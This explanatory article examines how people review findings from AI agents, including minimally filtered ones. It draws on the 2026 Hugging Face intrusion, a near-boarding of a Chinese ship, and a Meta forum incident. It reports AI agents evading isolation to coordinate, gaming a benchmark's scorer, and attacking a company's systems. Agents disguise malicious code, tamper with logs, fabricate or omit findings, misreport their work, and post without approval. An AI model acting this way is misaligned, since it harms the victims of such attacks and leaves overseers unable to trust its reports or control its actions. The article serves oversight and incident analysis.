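# Human review of conclusions reached by tool-using and minimally filtered AI models

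## What is reviewed, and what minimally filtered means

Human review of AI conclusions is the checking a person does after receiving a finding from an AI model and before acting on it. Organisations now give these models access to search engines, databases and command lines, and rely on what they report about security breaches or research questions. Some use models that refuse few or no requests, because ordinary safety filters also block legitimate work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in July 2026 commercial providers' filters blocked the company's analysis of an attack on its own systems, and its staff moved the work to a model on their own machines.

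In a hypothetical case, a company finds signs of a break-in on a server, gives an AI model nine days of logs and asks what the intruder did. The model works for six hours, runs 340 searches and scripts, and returns a one-page report that ends with the sentence "The intruder took no customer data." Because of that conclusion, the company may decide not to warn its customers.

The model in this case is an *agent*, which means it works through a task in many steps, calling outside programs and choosing each step based on the last result. It is also an *analysis agent* because it examines evidence for a human investigator. A *tool call* is one request to an outside program, here a single search or script. The *transcript* records the whole run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The *conclusion* is the claim about the world that the agent reports at the end and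 that someone may act on.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep a still fuller record for investigating incidents that involve agents, with the inputs and outputs of the model and every component around it. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. A search result is therefore better evidence for a reviewer than the agent's commentary on it.

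Reviewing a conclusion is different from approving an action. A person approving an action checks, before the tool call runs, whether the command could delete a file or send data somewhere it should not go. All 340 calls in the log case only read files, so a careful supervisor could approve every one of them and the report could still be wrong. The harm would come later, from people who believed the report's last sentence and did not warn their customers.

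The reviewer's basic tool is *source tracing*, which means following a claim back to the original record and checking that the record supports it. This is easy for a claim such as "the intruder logged in at 02:10", which a reviewer can check against one log line. Checking "the intruder took no customer data" is harder, because the reviewer has to work out where data could have left, whether the agent looked in all those places, and whether the logs would have recorded a transfer. Reviewers also make mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine did not mention. A *false alarm* is the opposite mistake, flagging a correct conclusion or acceptable conduct as faulty.

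### Four things people call unfiltered

Two safeguards can stop an AI model from fulfilling a request. Developers train most released models to refuse some requests, and the effect of that training is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its responses. A company that hosts a model may also run a *provider's filter*, a separate program that blocks requests or answers it classes as dangerous. People say "unfiltered" when either safeguard is missing, so the word covers four rather different arrangements.

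Switching off the provider's filter on a hosted model leaves the model itself unchanged. The system card (a developer's published test report) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 describes it and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 runs with the relevant safeguards lifted. Refusals learned in training remain. In Anthropic's tests, the later Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but still helped with security tasks that have both harmful and legitimate uses.

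A filter can change the outcome of an investigation without changing the model. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, it did somewhat better than its predecessor on most of them without safeguards, and about the same as its predecessor with safeguards. According to the card's list of revisions, one safeguard on Fable 5, for work on developing frontier language models, triggers a fallback to an Opus model, so one transcript could contain the work of two models.

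Some failures are cruder. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the raw records of 58 failed question-answering runs by Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 26 of the runs, the provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who saw only that answer would have taken it for the agents' conclusion.

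A *helpful-only model* is a developer's version of a model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic tested several such snapshots while developing Claude Opus 4.6, alongside others that had gone through broad safety training. A developer can use a helpful-only version to find out what a model could do if it did not refuse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful influence campaigns, for example, the helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run an operation by itself. The fully trained version kept refusing, so the test did not measure its skill. Because the two versions were trained differently, an error rate measured on one may not hold for the other.

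In a *refusal-removed model*, the model itself has also changed, because someone altered it after release so that it no longer refuses. Despite the name, the alteration can affect more than refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found that altered versions of two models made measurably different choices on a task the originals had never refused. This finding does not show whether the altered versions were also less accurate.

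In the remaining arrangement, the user runs an *open-weight model* as published. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and run it on their own machines, outside any provider's filter. The model still has its trained refusals, but the task does not trigger them. Hugging Face turned to a model of this sort, GLM-5.2. Such a model differs in nearly every way from the hosted model the user would otherwise have chosen, including its developer, its training and perhaps its level of skill. A gap in accuracy between the two is therefore weak evidence about what filters do.

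*Minimally filtered model* means a model that any of these routes has left with few or no refusals. Because the term covers several routes, a reviewer needs to know which one the investigator took. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact model and system version in every incident report, and the same request makes sense for a log analysis.

### Five kinds of error

The report on the break-in could be faulty in several ways, and each calls for a different check.

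| Kind of error | What it is | In the log case |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A statement that is wrong and that a record can correct | The report puts the intruder's last activity at 05:40. The log shows activity until 07:15. |
| Unsupported claim | A statement that the evidence gathered does not bear out, whether or not it happens to be true | "The backup server was not affected." The agent never opened the backup server's logs. |
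| Faulty inference | A step from true premises to something that does not follow | Outgoing traffic was normal that night, so no data left. The customer file is small enough to disappear in normal traffic. |
| Omission | A relevant finding or gap that the report leaves out | The network log has a 50-minute hole during the break-in. The agent's search revealed it, and the report does not mention it. |
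| Overstated certainty | A claim put more strongly than the evidence allows | "The intruder took no customer data", where the evidence supports only "the surviving logs show no transfer". |

The claim that the backup server is untouched is an error even if it is true, because nobody checked and the company will act as though somebody had. Tracing claims to their sources quickly exposes this error, and it exposes the wrong time too. It helps much less with the faulty inference, where every figure in the report matches the log but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

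Omissions are also hard to review because the report contains no sentence to trace. A reviewer can find them only by asking what the agent should have examined and comparing that with the transcript. Agents that omit something also tend to overstate their certainty. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement by Smyth and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

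Other classifications start from the agent's process. Ezell and colleagues divide failures into those of observation (missing an input), understanding (misjudging what an input means), decision-making and the execution of actions. Wang and colleagues record where in a run the fault began, and distinguish between wrong decisions, fabrications and misread results. Those schemes suit a developer who wants to repair the agent. A reviewer starts with a finished sentence, and at first cannot tell whether the agent misread the 07:15 entry or made up the 05:40 one. Either way, the sentence states a false fact, and the company needs to know that before it looks for the cause.

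### The arithmetic of long chains

A simple formula often comes up in discussions of long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, if the steps are independent of one another, and if the agent never repairs a mistake, then the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p* to the power *n*. At 98% reliability per step, 20 steps all succeed 0.98²⁰ of the time, or about 67%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length at which the chance of a flawless run drops to some level *s*:

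*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

By this calculation, an agent with 98% reliability per step has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99%, the number rises to about 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete with the same odds.

For the 340 tool calls in the log case, the formula predicts about one flawless run in a thousand. This greatly understates the chance that the conclusion is right. The formula applies only to steps that the result depends on, and in a real investigation many searches are dead ends where a mistake doesn't affect the result. It also doesn't account for agents correcting their mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), read samples of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which had often repeated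 the action that failed.

A toy model from Wang and colleagues, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how much repair matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps (0.97¹⁰⁰). If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% are clean.

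However, agents depend on error signals to correct their mistakes. In a simulated survival environment, *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error signal prompted them. Wang and colleagues cite a test by Kraishan (2026) with deliberately broken tools. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents pointed it out 91% of the time. When it returned a wrong value that looked believable, they did so only 59% of the time. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that when models check their own reasoning without outside feedback, accuracy does not reliably improve and can fall. In log analysis, a search over the wrong dates returns an empty result instead of an error message, and that result looks the same as evidence that nothing happened.

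The formula is too optimistic in a different respect, since it assumes that a mistake affects only one step. Suppose the agent in the log case assumes, in its third step, that the server's timestamps are in local time when they are in UTC. Every later search then covers the wrong hours. Each search is correct given the assumption, and the results agree with one another, so the report looks well corroborated. A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time, taking earlier results as given, will find one fault in 340 steps and may well think it minor.

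Wang and colleagues retell a run that failed in a similar way. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Earlier errors can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as right if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose, even in very large models. It did not fall in the Qwen3 models when they ran in "thinking" mode, which works through the problem before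 each answer. The task is artificial and the models date from 2025, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current agents.

Researchers have not settled whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a real task. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk per minute of human working time might explain the data, but in 2026 he abandoned this idea for a risk that declines during the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual curves of success against task length cannot establish a decline. If every task carries a constant risk but some tasks are harder than others, averaging them produces a curve that flattens with length, just as if the risk fell during each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Under assumptions that the data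 cannot verify, Zhao's analysis of such runs counts against a falling risk for five leading models in one release of the data. In a later release, the result depends on how the human working times were obtained. Reviewers therefore cannot judge from success rates alone whether the agent's fifth hour in the logs deserves more trust than its first.

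## Two AI-assisted investigations of the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, two teams investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their task was a much larger version of the log case. They had to work out what an intruder had done from more records than people could read in the time available, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. Both teams described how they worked.

The attack started inside OpenAI, which was running a test called ExploitGym in July 2026. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw, but the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack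 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and lost their access on July 13.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction with GLM-5.2

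Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its responders then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face, the agents rebuilt the timeline, picked out traces that could reveal the intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

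The agents ran on GLM-5.2 because providers' filters had blocked requests to hosted models. The filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker when the responder submitted attack commands and malicious code. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, on Hugging Face's machines.

The time saved is the company's own estimate, since nobody did the work without the agents for comparison, and it covers only speed. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face gave no error rate for the agents and did not say how many of their findings a person had checked or what those checks had found. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists, but it is unclear whether they reviewed the agents' conclusions.

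Eleven days later the company published a technical timeline of the attack. It names four authors and, by the count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, more than 130 other signatories. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's passage on method, which describes more checking than the disclosure did. The responders recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that the attackers had used, and matched them with records from Hugging Face's platform. GLM-5.2 helped them decode most of the attackers' payloads (the code and data sent during the attack), which the agents had split into pieces and encrypted.

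Matching two sets of records is a good safeguard against invention, because a command made up by GLM-5.2 would normally have no match in the platform's records. Decoding can also be checked, because a wrong key usually produces gibberish and anyone can run the decoding again. Sorting real damage from decoys has no comparable test, since it depends on judging what an event meant. Readers would most like to know what people checked in this part of the work, but Hugging Face's description of the method includes no figures on those checks or on mistakes.

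The logs also did not show whose agents these were. On July 16 Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk by OpenAI to describe how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

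### Evidence that the attackers made up

Tracing a claim to its source works only if the source is accurate. After an ordinary break-in, investigators usually assume that log entries record real events, because an intruder would have to plant false ones deliberately. AI agents produce false traces without trying to. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report for heads of corporate security, lists invented log entries among the signs of an AI-driven attack.

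Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, described the problem in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. The 17,000 events the responders worked through were full of the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. A monologue can mention a step that the agent planned but never took, or one that it wrongly believed had worked. The benchmark code looked dangerous because the benchmark, ExploitGym, is a test of breaking into software.

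Suppose an analysis agent concludes that the attacking agent installed a hidden program on a server. A reviewer follows the claim back to the log and finds an entry that supports it word for word. The claim may still be false, because the attacking agent wrote the entry. Reading the entry more carefully or asking a second analysis agent to read it won't help. The reviewer needs a record that the attacking agent did not produce, such as the server's own list of running programs. Hugging Face's platform logs could provide such a record for many events.

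According to SANS, the responders could not tell the scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies known to be sound. Lee recommends this over reconstructing an attack path that may be partly invented. Rebuilding is the safer choice because trusting a wrong reconstruction could leave the intruder inside, while rebuilding a healthy server only wastes some work. Lee tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for the paper he co-wrote, but the argument for rebuilding doesn't depend on that enthusiasm.

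A rebuilt server is safe to use, but rebuilding it does not show what data the attackers took before they lost access. The published accounts of what they took are hard to reconcile. On July 16 Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. According to the SANS article, Hugging Face said the attackers took no user data. Yet Wijk and colleagues report that many agents helped to download private datasets, and that agents shared private database records and the contents of private repositories on their message board. The statements may be compatible if "user data" has a narrow meaning, but someone who read only the SANS sentence would get a more reassuring picture.

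Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs reviewed does not mean that no data got out. The report in the log case overstated its certainty in the same way, but in this instance people shortened the claim.

Hugging Face later corrected one point in its timeline, the length of the incident. Dubach explains that the correction concerned wording. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, from the first action on July 9 at 02:28 UTC to the last on July 13 at 14:14. Activity inside Hugging Face's own systems lasted about two and a half days, because the attackers did not get in until July 11. Both figures come from the same timestamps and differ only in where the count starts. Companies use the length of an incident to decide which logs to search and how much exposure to assume. Nothing published connects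 the wording to GLM-5.2, so the correction is not evidence of an error in the AI analysis.

### Six days at OpenAI

The other team had access to the attackers' transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between late July and mid-August 2026. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 at usual prices. It also supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the published report.

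OpenAI gave the team 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and the team identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files among them. The transcripts were harder for people to review because each was often many millions of tokens long (a token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word).

The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the analysis. Some of these agents managed large teams of other agents. The provider's filters also hindered this investigation, and OpenAI had to switch off its cybersecurity filters for the team, a change the investigators call crucial. For some of the work, OpenAI supplied a version they describe as "rail-free". Both investigations relied on minimally filtered models, but neither tested whether less filtering made the models less accurate.

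A typical task was what the team calls a classifier sweep. GPT-5.6 Sol checked every transcript for one thing, such as whether an agent had tried to warn a human. It listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, investigated some of the transcripts further, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve such sweeps over the full set. In all, their agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The team found this writing often hard to understand and poor at highlighting what mattered most.

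By the time a person read about an event, two agents might already have interpreted it. This matters when reading the finding about the attackers' motives. The investigators write in their opening summary that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer and less about stealing answers, whereas SANS had reported in July that the models were hunting for the answers.

The evidence for the newer account includes labels that AI analysis agents gave to 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other runs. When an analysis agent had to pick one main motive for each attacker, it chose the scorer for roughly 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators also quote messages and reasoning from individual agents that fit the newer account,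 so it doesn't rest on the labels alone. But they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the labels in detail.

### The errors the team caught

Wijk and colleagues begin their discussion of this method by admitting that they "heavily delegated" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They say they took some time to catch a number of the agents' errors and poor judgement calls. The main examples are in two footnotes, and others appear elsewhere in their report.

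| What went wrong | How long it went unnoticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An agent preparing an early draft of a figure missed a large amount of data | "For some time" | Not reported |
| An agent described several differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up | Not reported | Not reported |
| An agent wrote up a deceptive act by an attacker without making clear that it was malicious | Not reported | Not reported; a second agent's review did not correct it |
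| An agent looked for the authors of 15 messages about the attack and found 3, when at least 6 were in the data | Until OpenAI repeated the search | OpenAI searched in more detail |
| A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 cases, of which 3 to 6 were real | Not reported | Not reported |
| An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that were wrong | Not reported | The claims did not survive scrutiny |

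The many gaps in the table limit what a reviewer can learn from it. Without knowing how the investigators noticed the missing data, for instance, a reviewer can't tell which check would have exposed it sooner. The table also includes only errors that somebody caught, so it shows some of the kinds of mistake these agents make but is little help in estimating how often they make them.

Two of the rows include counts. Of the ten cases in the sweep about alerting humans, between four and seven were false, and the search for authors missed at least half of the authors it could have found. Both counts show how misleading an agent's raw output can be. Had the team published all ten cases, it would have reported about two or three times as many as there were. Neither count is a general error rate, however. The sweep was for something very rare, and even an accurate classifier will then produce many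 false hits for every real one.

Missing data in a figure is an omission, which is hard to spot because an incomplete chart looks just like a complete one. Invented differences between two datasets are false claims, which a reviewer can expose by opening both datasets. The write-up of the deceptive act is harder to classify because each statement in it may have been true.

In that episode, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, labelling it as routine network diagnostics. The analysis agent described the event but did not make clear that it was a disguised attack, and the investigators judged its account substantially misleading. They then had another analysis agent review the matter. Wijk and colleagues report that the reviewing agent thought the first might have *overstated* how worrying the behaviour was,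 because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the attacker might have believed that the repository's owner had too.

The agents that gave approval on the message board were cheating on their tests, and many were attacking Hugging Face. The second opinion was meant to check the first, but it was even further from the investigators' own reading. Both opinions came from agents running on the same model, so a shared tendency to see the attacker's side would explain both. A reviewer who treats agreement between two copies of one model as confirmation could be counting the same mistake twice.

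The investigators also misread the word "PHASEONE", which they kept seeing on the message board. At first they believed it meant a phase in one of the agents' joint projects. They did not learn until their third visit, about two weeks after the first, that it was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They do not say whether the mistake came from a person or an analysis agent. Tracing individual messages would not have exposed it quickly, because an order from PHASEONE looks much like an order about phase one. The team needed a fuller set of transcripts that showed who had written each message.

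### An examiner that had taken part

The investigators give three reasons why their reliance on agents limits their findings. One is that errors probably remain. They checked as much as they could by hand, but even spot checks were slow because a message or a snippet of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. They therefore had to defer substantially to the agents.

Another problem is bias in what the agents selected and how they described it. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, as it did with the disguised change to the code. The investigators worry that this made the attackers' reasoning look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive. Because they expect the bias to run in these directions, a reader can work out which findings it would affect most.

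One of the less certain findings is that the attackers only rarely and weakly reasoned about hiding from humans. An examiner inclined to excuse them would report this whether or not it was true. OpenAI's researchers had formed a similar impression, which gives the finding some support. Another is that the agents achieved things together that even long-running agents could not have managed alone. The investigators say that the difficulty of some of these feats is hard to judge without further experiments. The counts of messages and files are much more reliable, because they come mostly from fixed text patterns and don't depend on a model's bias.

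The last reason is that the analysis agents might have been deceiving the team. Of the transcripts from agents that had used the message board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was examining them. Copies of it had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators add that reading those transcripts might have given the analysis agents the idea of colluding. They did not notice any analysis agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

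This problem differs from that of perspective and needs different remedies. Clearer instructions can help with a model that drifts into the attacker's point of view, and the team did get somewhat better results by changing its prompts, but instructions are of little use against a model that is deliberately misleading its users. A second reader is more promising, either a person or a model with a separate origin. Hugging Face had such a reader without planning for it, since GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai and was not among the models identified in the attack. OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on its own premises for the same purpose, which would have kept the confidential transcripts in-house. That model would have made its own errors, but it would have been less likely to share those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

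### How the team checked the work

The check that most changed the investigation was of the data, and only indirectly of the agents' conclusions. During the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the message board and had an analysis agent look for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent could identify the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them, which suggested coverage of roughly 30%.

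By then the team had submitted a draft report, with a warning that it might be missing important events. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier set and had been selected by a simple text search that the investigators could inspect. The new material changed the report substantially. Before the third visit, the team had been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The new transcripts let it follow whole projects from message to message.

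On the third visit the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. The analysis agent found the exact tool call behind 93 of them. For about six more it found the probable author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript broke off too early. It found no author for one message. (As printed, the detailed breakdown adds up to 101.) The team concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts have gaps, it estimated that they record a little over 90% of the activity. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' working environments had been reset, gave a similar figure for one source of those gaps.

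An unreliable agent could still test whether the data were complete, because it had to point to a particular tool call in a transcript, which a person can open and compare with the message. Its most likely mistake was to miss an author who was there, as happened on the second visit. This makes the data look less complete than they are, so the test was more likely to be too strict than too lenient. A reviewer has no such definite evidence for checking the same agent's verdict on whether an attacker meant to deceive anyone.

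The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators and their agents built a program to estimate them from the moments when an attacker saw a clock. To test the program, they hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and had it estimate each one. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, which made the test easier than the real task, so the team also obtained the true times of 20 actions from OpenAI. In that small sample, the estimates were off by a few minutes at most.

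When a test went badly, the investigators sometimes made the claim less specific. One classifier could not reliably tell two of the agents' cheating projects apart, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts, giving up some detail to avoid showing a distinction the data could not support.

The investigators manually read many messages and parts of many transcripts, but their analysis agents had usually chosen those parts. This reading could show that an agent had misdescribed a passage, but not what it had passed over. To check for omissions, the team relied on passages it picked at random and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out. The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because attacking agents had tampered with parts of at least 7% of them, although the cases the team found were small and easy to spot.

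### Why the team used agents anyway

The investigators say that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. A rough calculation supports this. If the 1,300 transcripts had averaged only one million tokens each, they would have contained around a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them once.

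They also think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports, with better-judged levels of certainty. They are therefore less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand. No human team did the same work for comparison, so their judgment that people would have done better is expert opinion, though it comes from people who spent six days correcting the agents.

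Besides the amount of data, the deadline limited how much people could review. By the end, the team did not need more powerful agents, since OpenAI had raised the limit on the agents' reading speed to 400 million tokens a minute. But people did not have time to read much of the analysis from two of the twelve sweeps, on joint projects and on team structures, or from the final version of a third, on evading security checks. The classification of messages by project finished at the last minute, before anyone could look at what context the classifier had received. With the same agents and a few more weeks, the three investigators could have read those results and opened more of the transcripts behind them.

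## False findings that reached people who could act on them

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack knew that AI agents had done most of the reading, and they could check the logs or transcripts. People further from the work often don't know that an AI was involved and can't check its work. In three incidents in 2026, an AI model's false statement went out to people who had not seen the model at work. US military commanders nearly acted on one, an engineer at Meta did act on one, and a spam filter stopped one from reaching the Philadelphia police.

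### A Chinese ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

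According to CNN's reporting, as retold in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the material on board. It may have misread a record, made something up or drawn a bad inference from accurate records. One source called the error a "hallucination", which suggests the chatbot made something up, but people use that word for almost any chatbot mistake.

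The claim was hard to trace because it mixed public and secret material. To check it, a reader would have needed the manifest, the public information and the intercepts, and would have had to know which of them the identification relied on. Such a mixture can also make it look as though the public and secret material each confirmed the claim, when the chatbot may have used one to fill a gap in the other.

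The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military decision-makers usually treat this kind of document as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate.

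As far as anyone has reported, this second use of AI added no evidence. But it removed the most obvious sign that the claim was weak. Anyone looking at the chat window could see the analyst's question and that a chatbot had answered it. The finished report left out both, and officials learned of the chatbot only when they looked into where the report had come from.

Reformatting can also remove doubt from the wording. In the log case, the agent might note that the surviving logs show no transfer and that 50 minutes are missing. A model asked to turn those notes into a one-page report for management may write, "The intruder took no customer data." This version is far more persuasive, even though nobody has done any more searching. The ship report may have lost doubts in this way, but that is a guess, because the press accounts do not quote the chatbot's first answer.

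Readers also take a professional format as evidence of effort. Before chatbots, a properly laid-out intelligence report meant that an analyst had spent time on it, probably including some on the evidence. A chatbot can produce the same layout in seconds for a claim that nobody has examined.

Some veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian version of the story. Several sources said that young analysts in particular trust the tools too readily, which would be a form of automation bias. Both claims are impressions, with no measurements to support them.

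According to CNN, as quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were already in the air when officials "dug deeper" into the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the operation.

The accounts leave out why the officials looked again and how they established that the identification was wrong. They may have followed a rule that requires a second look before any boarding, which could also catch the next such error, or the military may have been lucky that one person had doubts. Intelligence experts cited by Hindustan Times said the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce, which makes luck more likely. Either way, the commanders who first received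 the report could have asked the analyst what the identification was based on before any aircraft took off.

The claim that the report was "entirely false" comes from one source. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so the case cannot show whether filters made a difference. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, adds that Central Command, which leads US forces in the region, had not replied by publication.

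### How the ship story changed in retelling

Other outlets repeated CNN's story with less uncertainty. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* makes the planned operation sound more violent than CNN did. *False AI Intel Nearly Put U.S. Troops Aboard Chinese Ship* (Davis, 2026), a short post that cites a Rolling Stone article, treats as settled a question that CNN had left open.

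| Detail | CNN's version | Retold version | Retold by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who described the boarding party | Two of the four sources | All four sources | Ynet |
| What the military was about to do | Intercept and board the ship | Attack the ship | Engadget |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown, either commercial or government | "A Pentagon chatbot" | Davis |
| Who misidentified the cargo | The chatbot | The analyst, in the page's summary; the chatbot, in the article | The Straits Times |
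| Who found the error | Officials | Analysts | Davis |

The change in the last row matters most for anyone designing a review. In CNN's account, an analyst wrote the report and sent it out without noticing the error, and officials found it later. Davis's version suggests that analysts catch such mistakes, and an organisation that believed this might leave the checking to whoever had used the chatbot. People can therefore strengthen a claim when they repeat it, as models can. A reader who saw only one of these articles would have no reason to suspect a change.

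### Advice on a forum at Meta

In the March 2026 incident at Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, according to Futurism, which relayed reports by The Information and The Verge. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which contained inaccurate information. For almost two hours, engineers then had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

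Someone acted on this error before anyone caught it. The engineer who had prompted the agent was the obvious person to read the answer first, but the agent posted it before the engineer could. Reviewing a conclusion and approving an action usually happen at different times. Here, one check could have done both. If the agent had needed permission to post, the engineer would have seen the advice before anyone else did, though they might not have noticed the mistake.

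A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent only answered a question. The spokesperson also said the employee who dealt with it knew it was a bot, citing the employee's own reply in the thread and a footer disclaimer that identified the bot. The company believes further checks would have prevented the incident.

Meta offered these details in the agent's defence, but they suggest that labels alone may not solve the problem. Commanders who read the ship report apparently had no warning that AI had helped to write it, but the employee at Meta did have a warning and followed the agent's advice anyway. A label can give readers a reason to check, but they still need the time and knowledge to do so.

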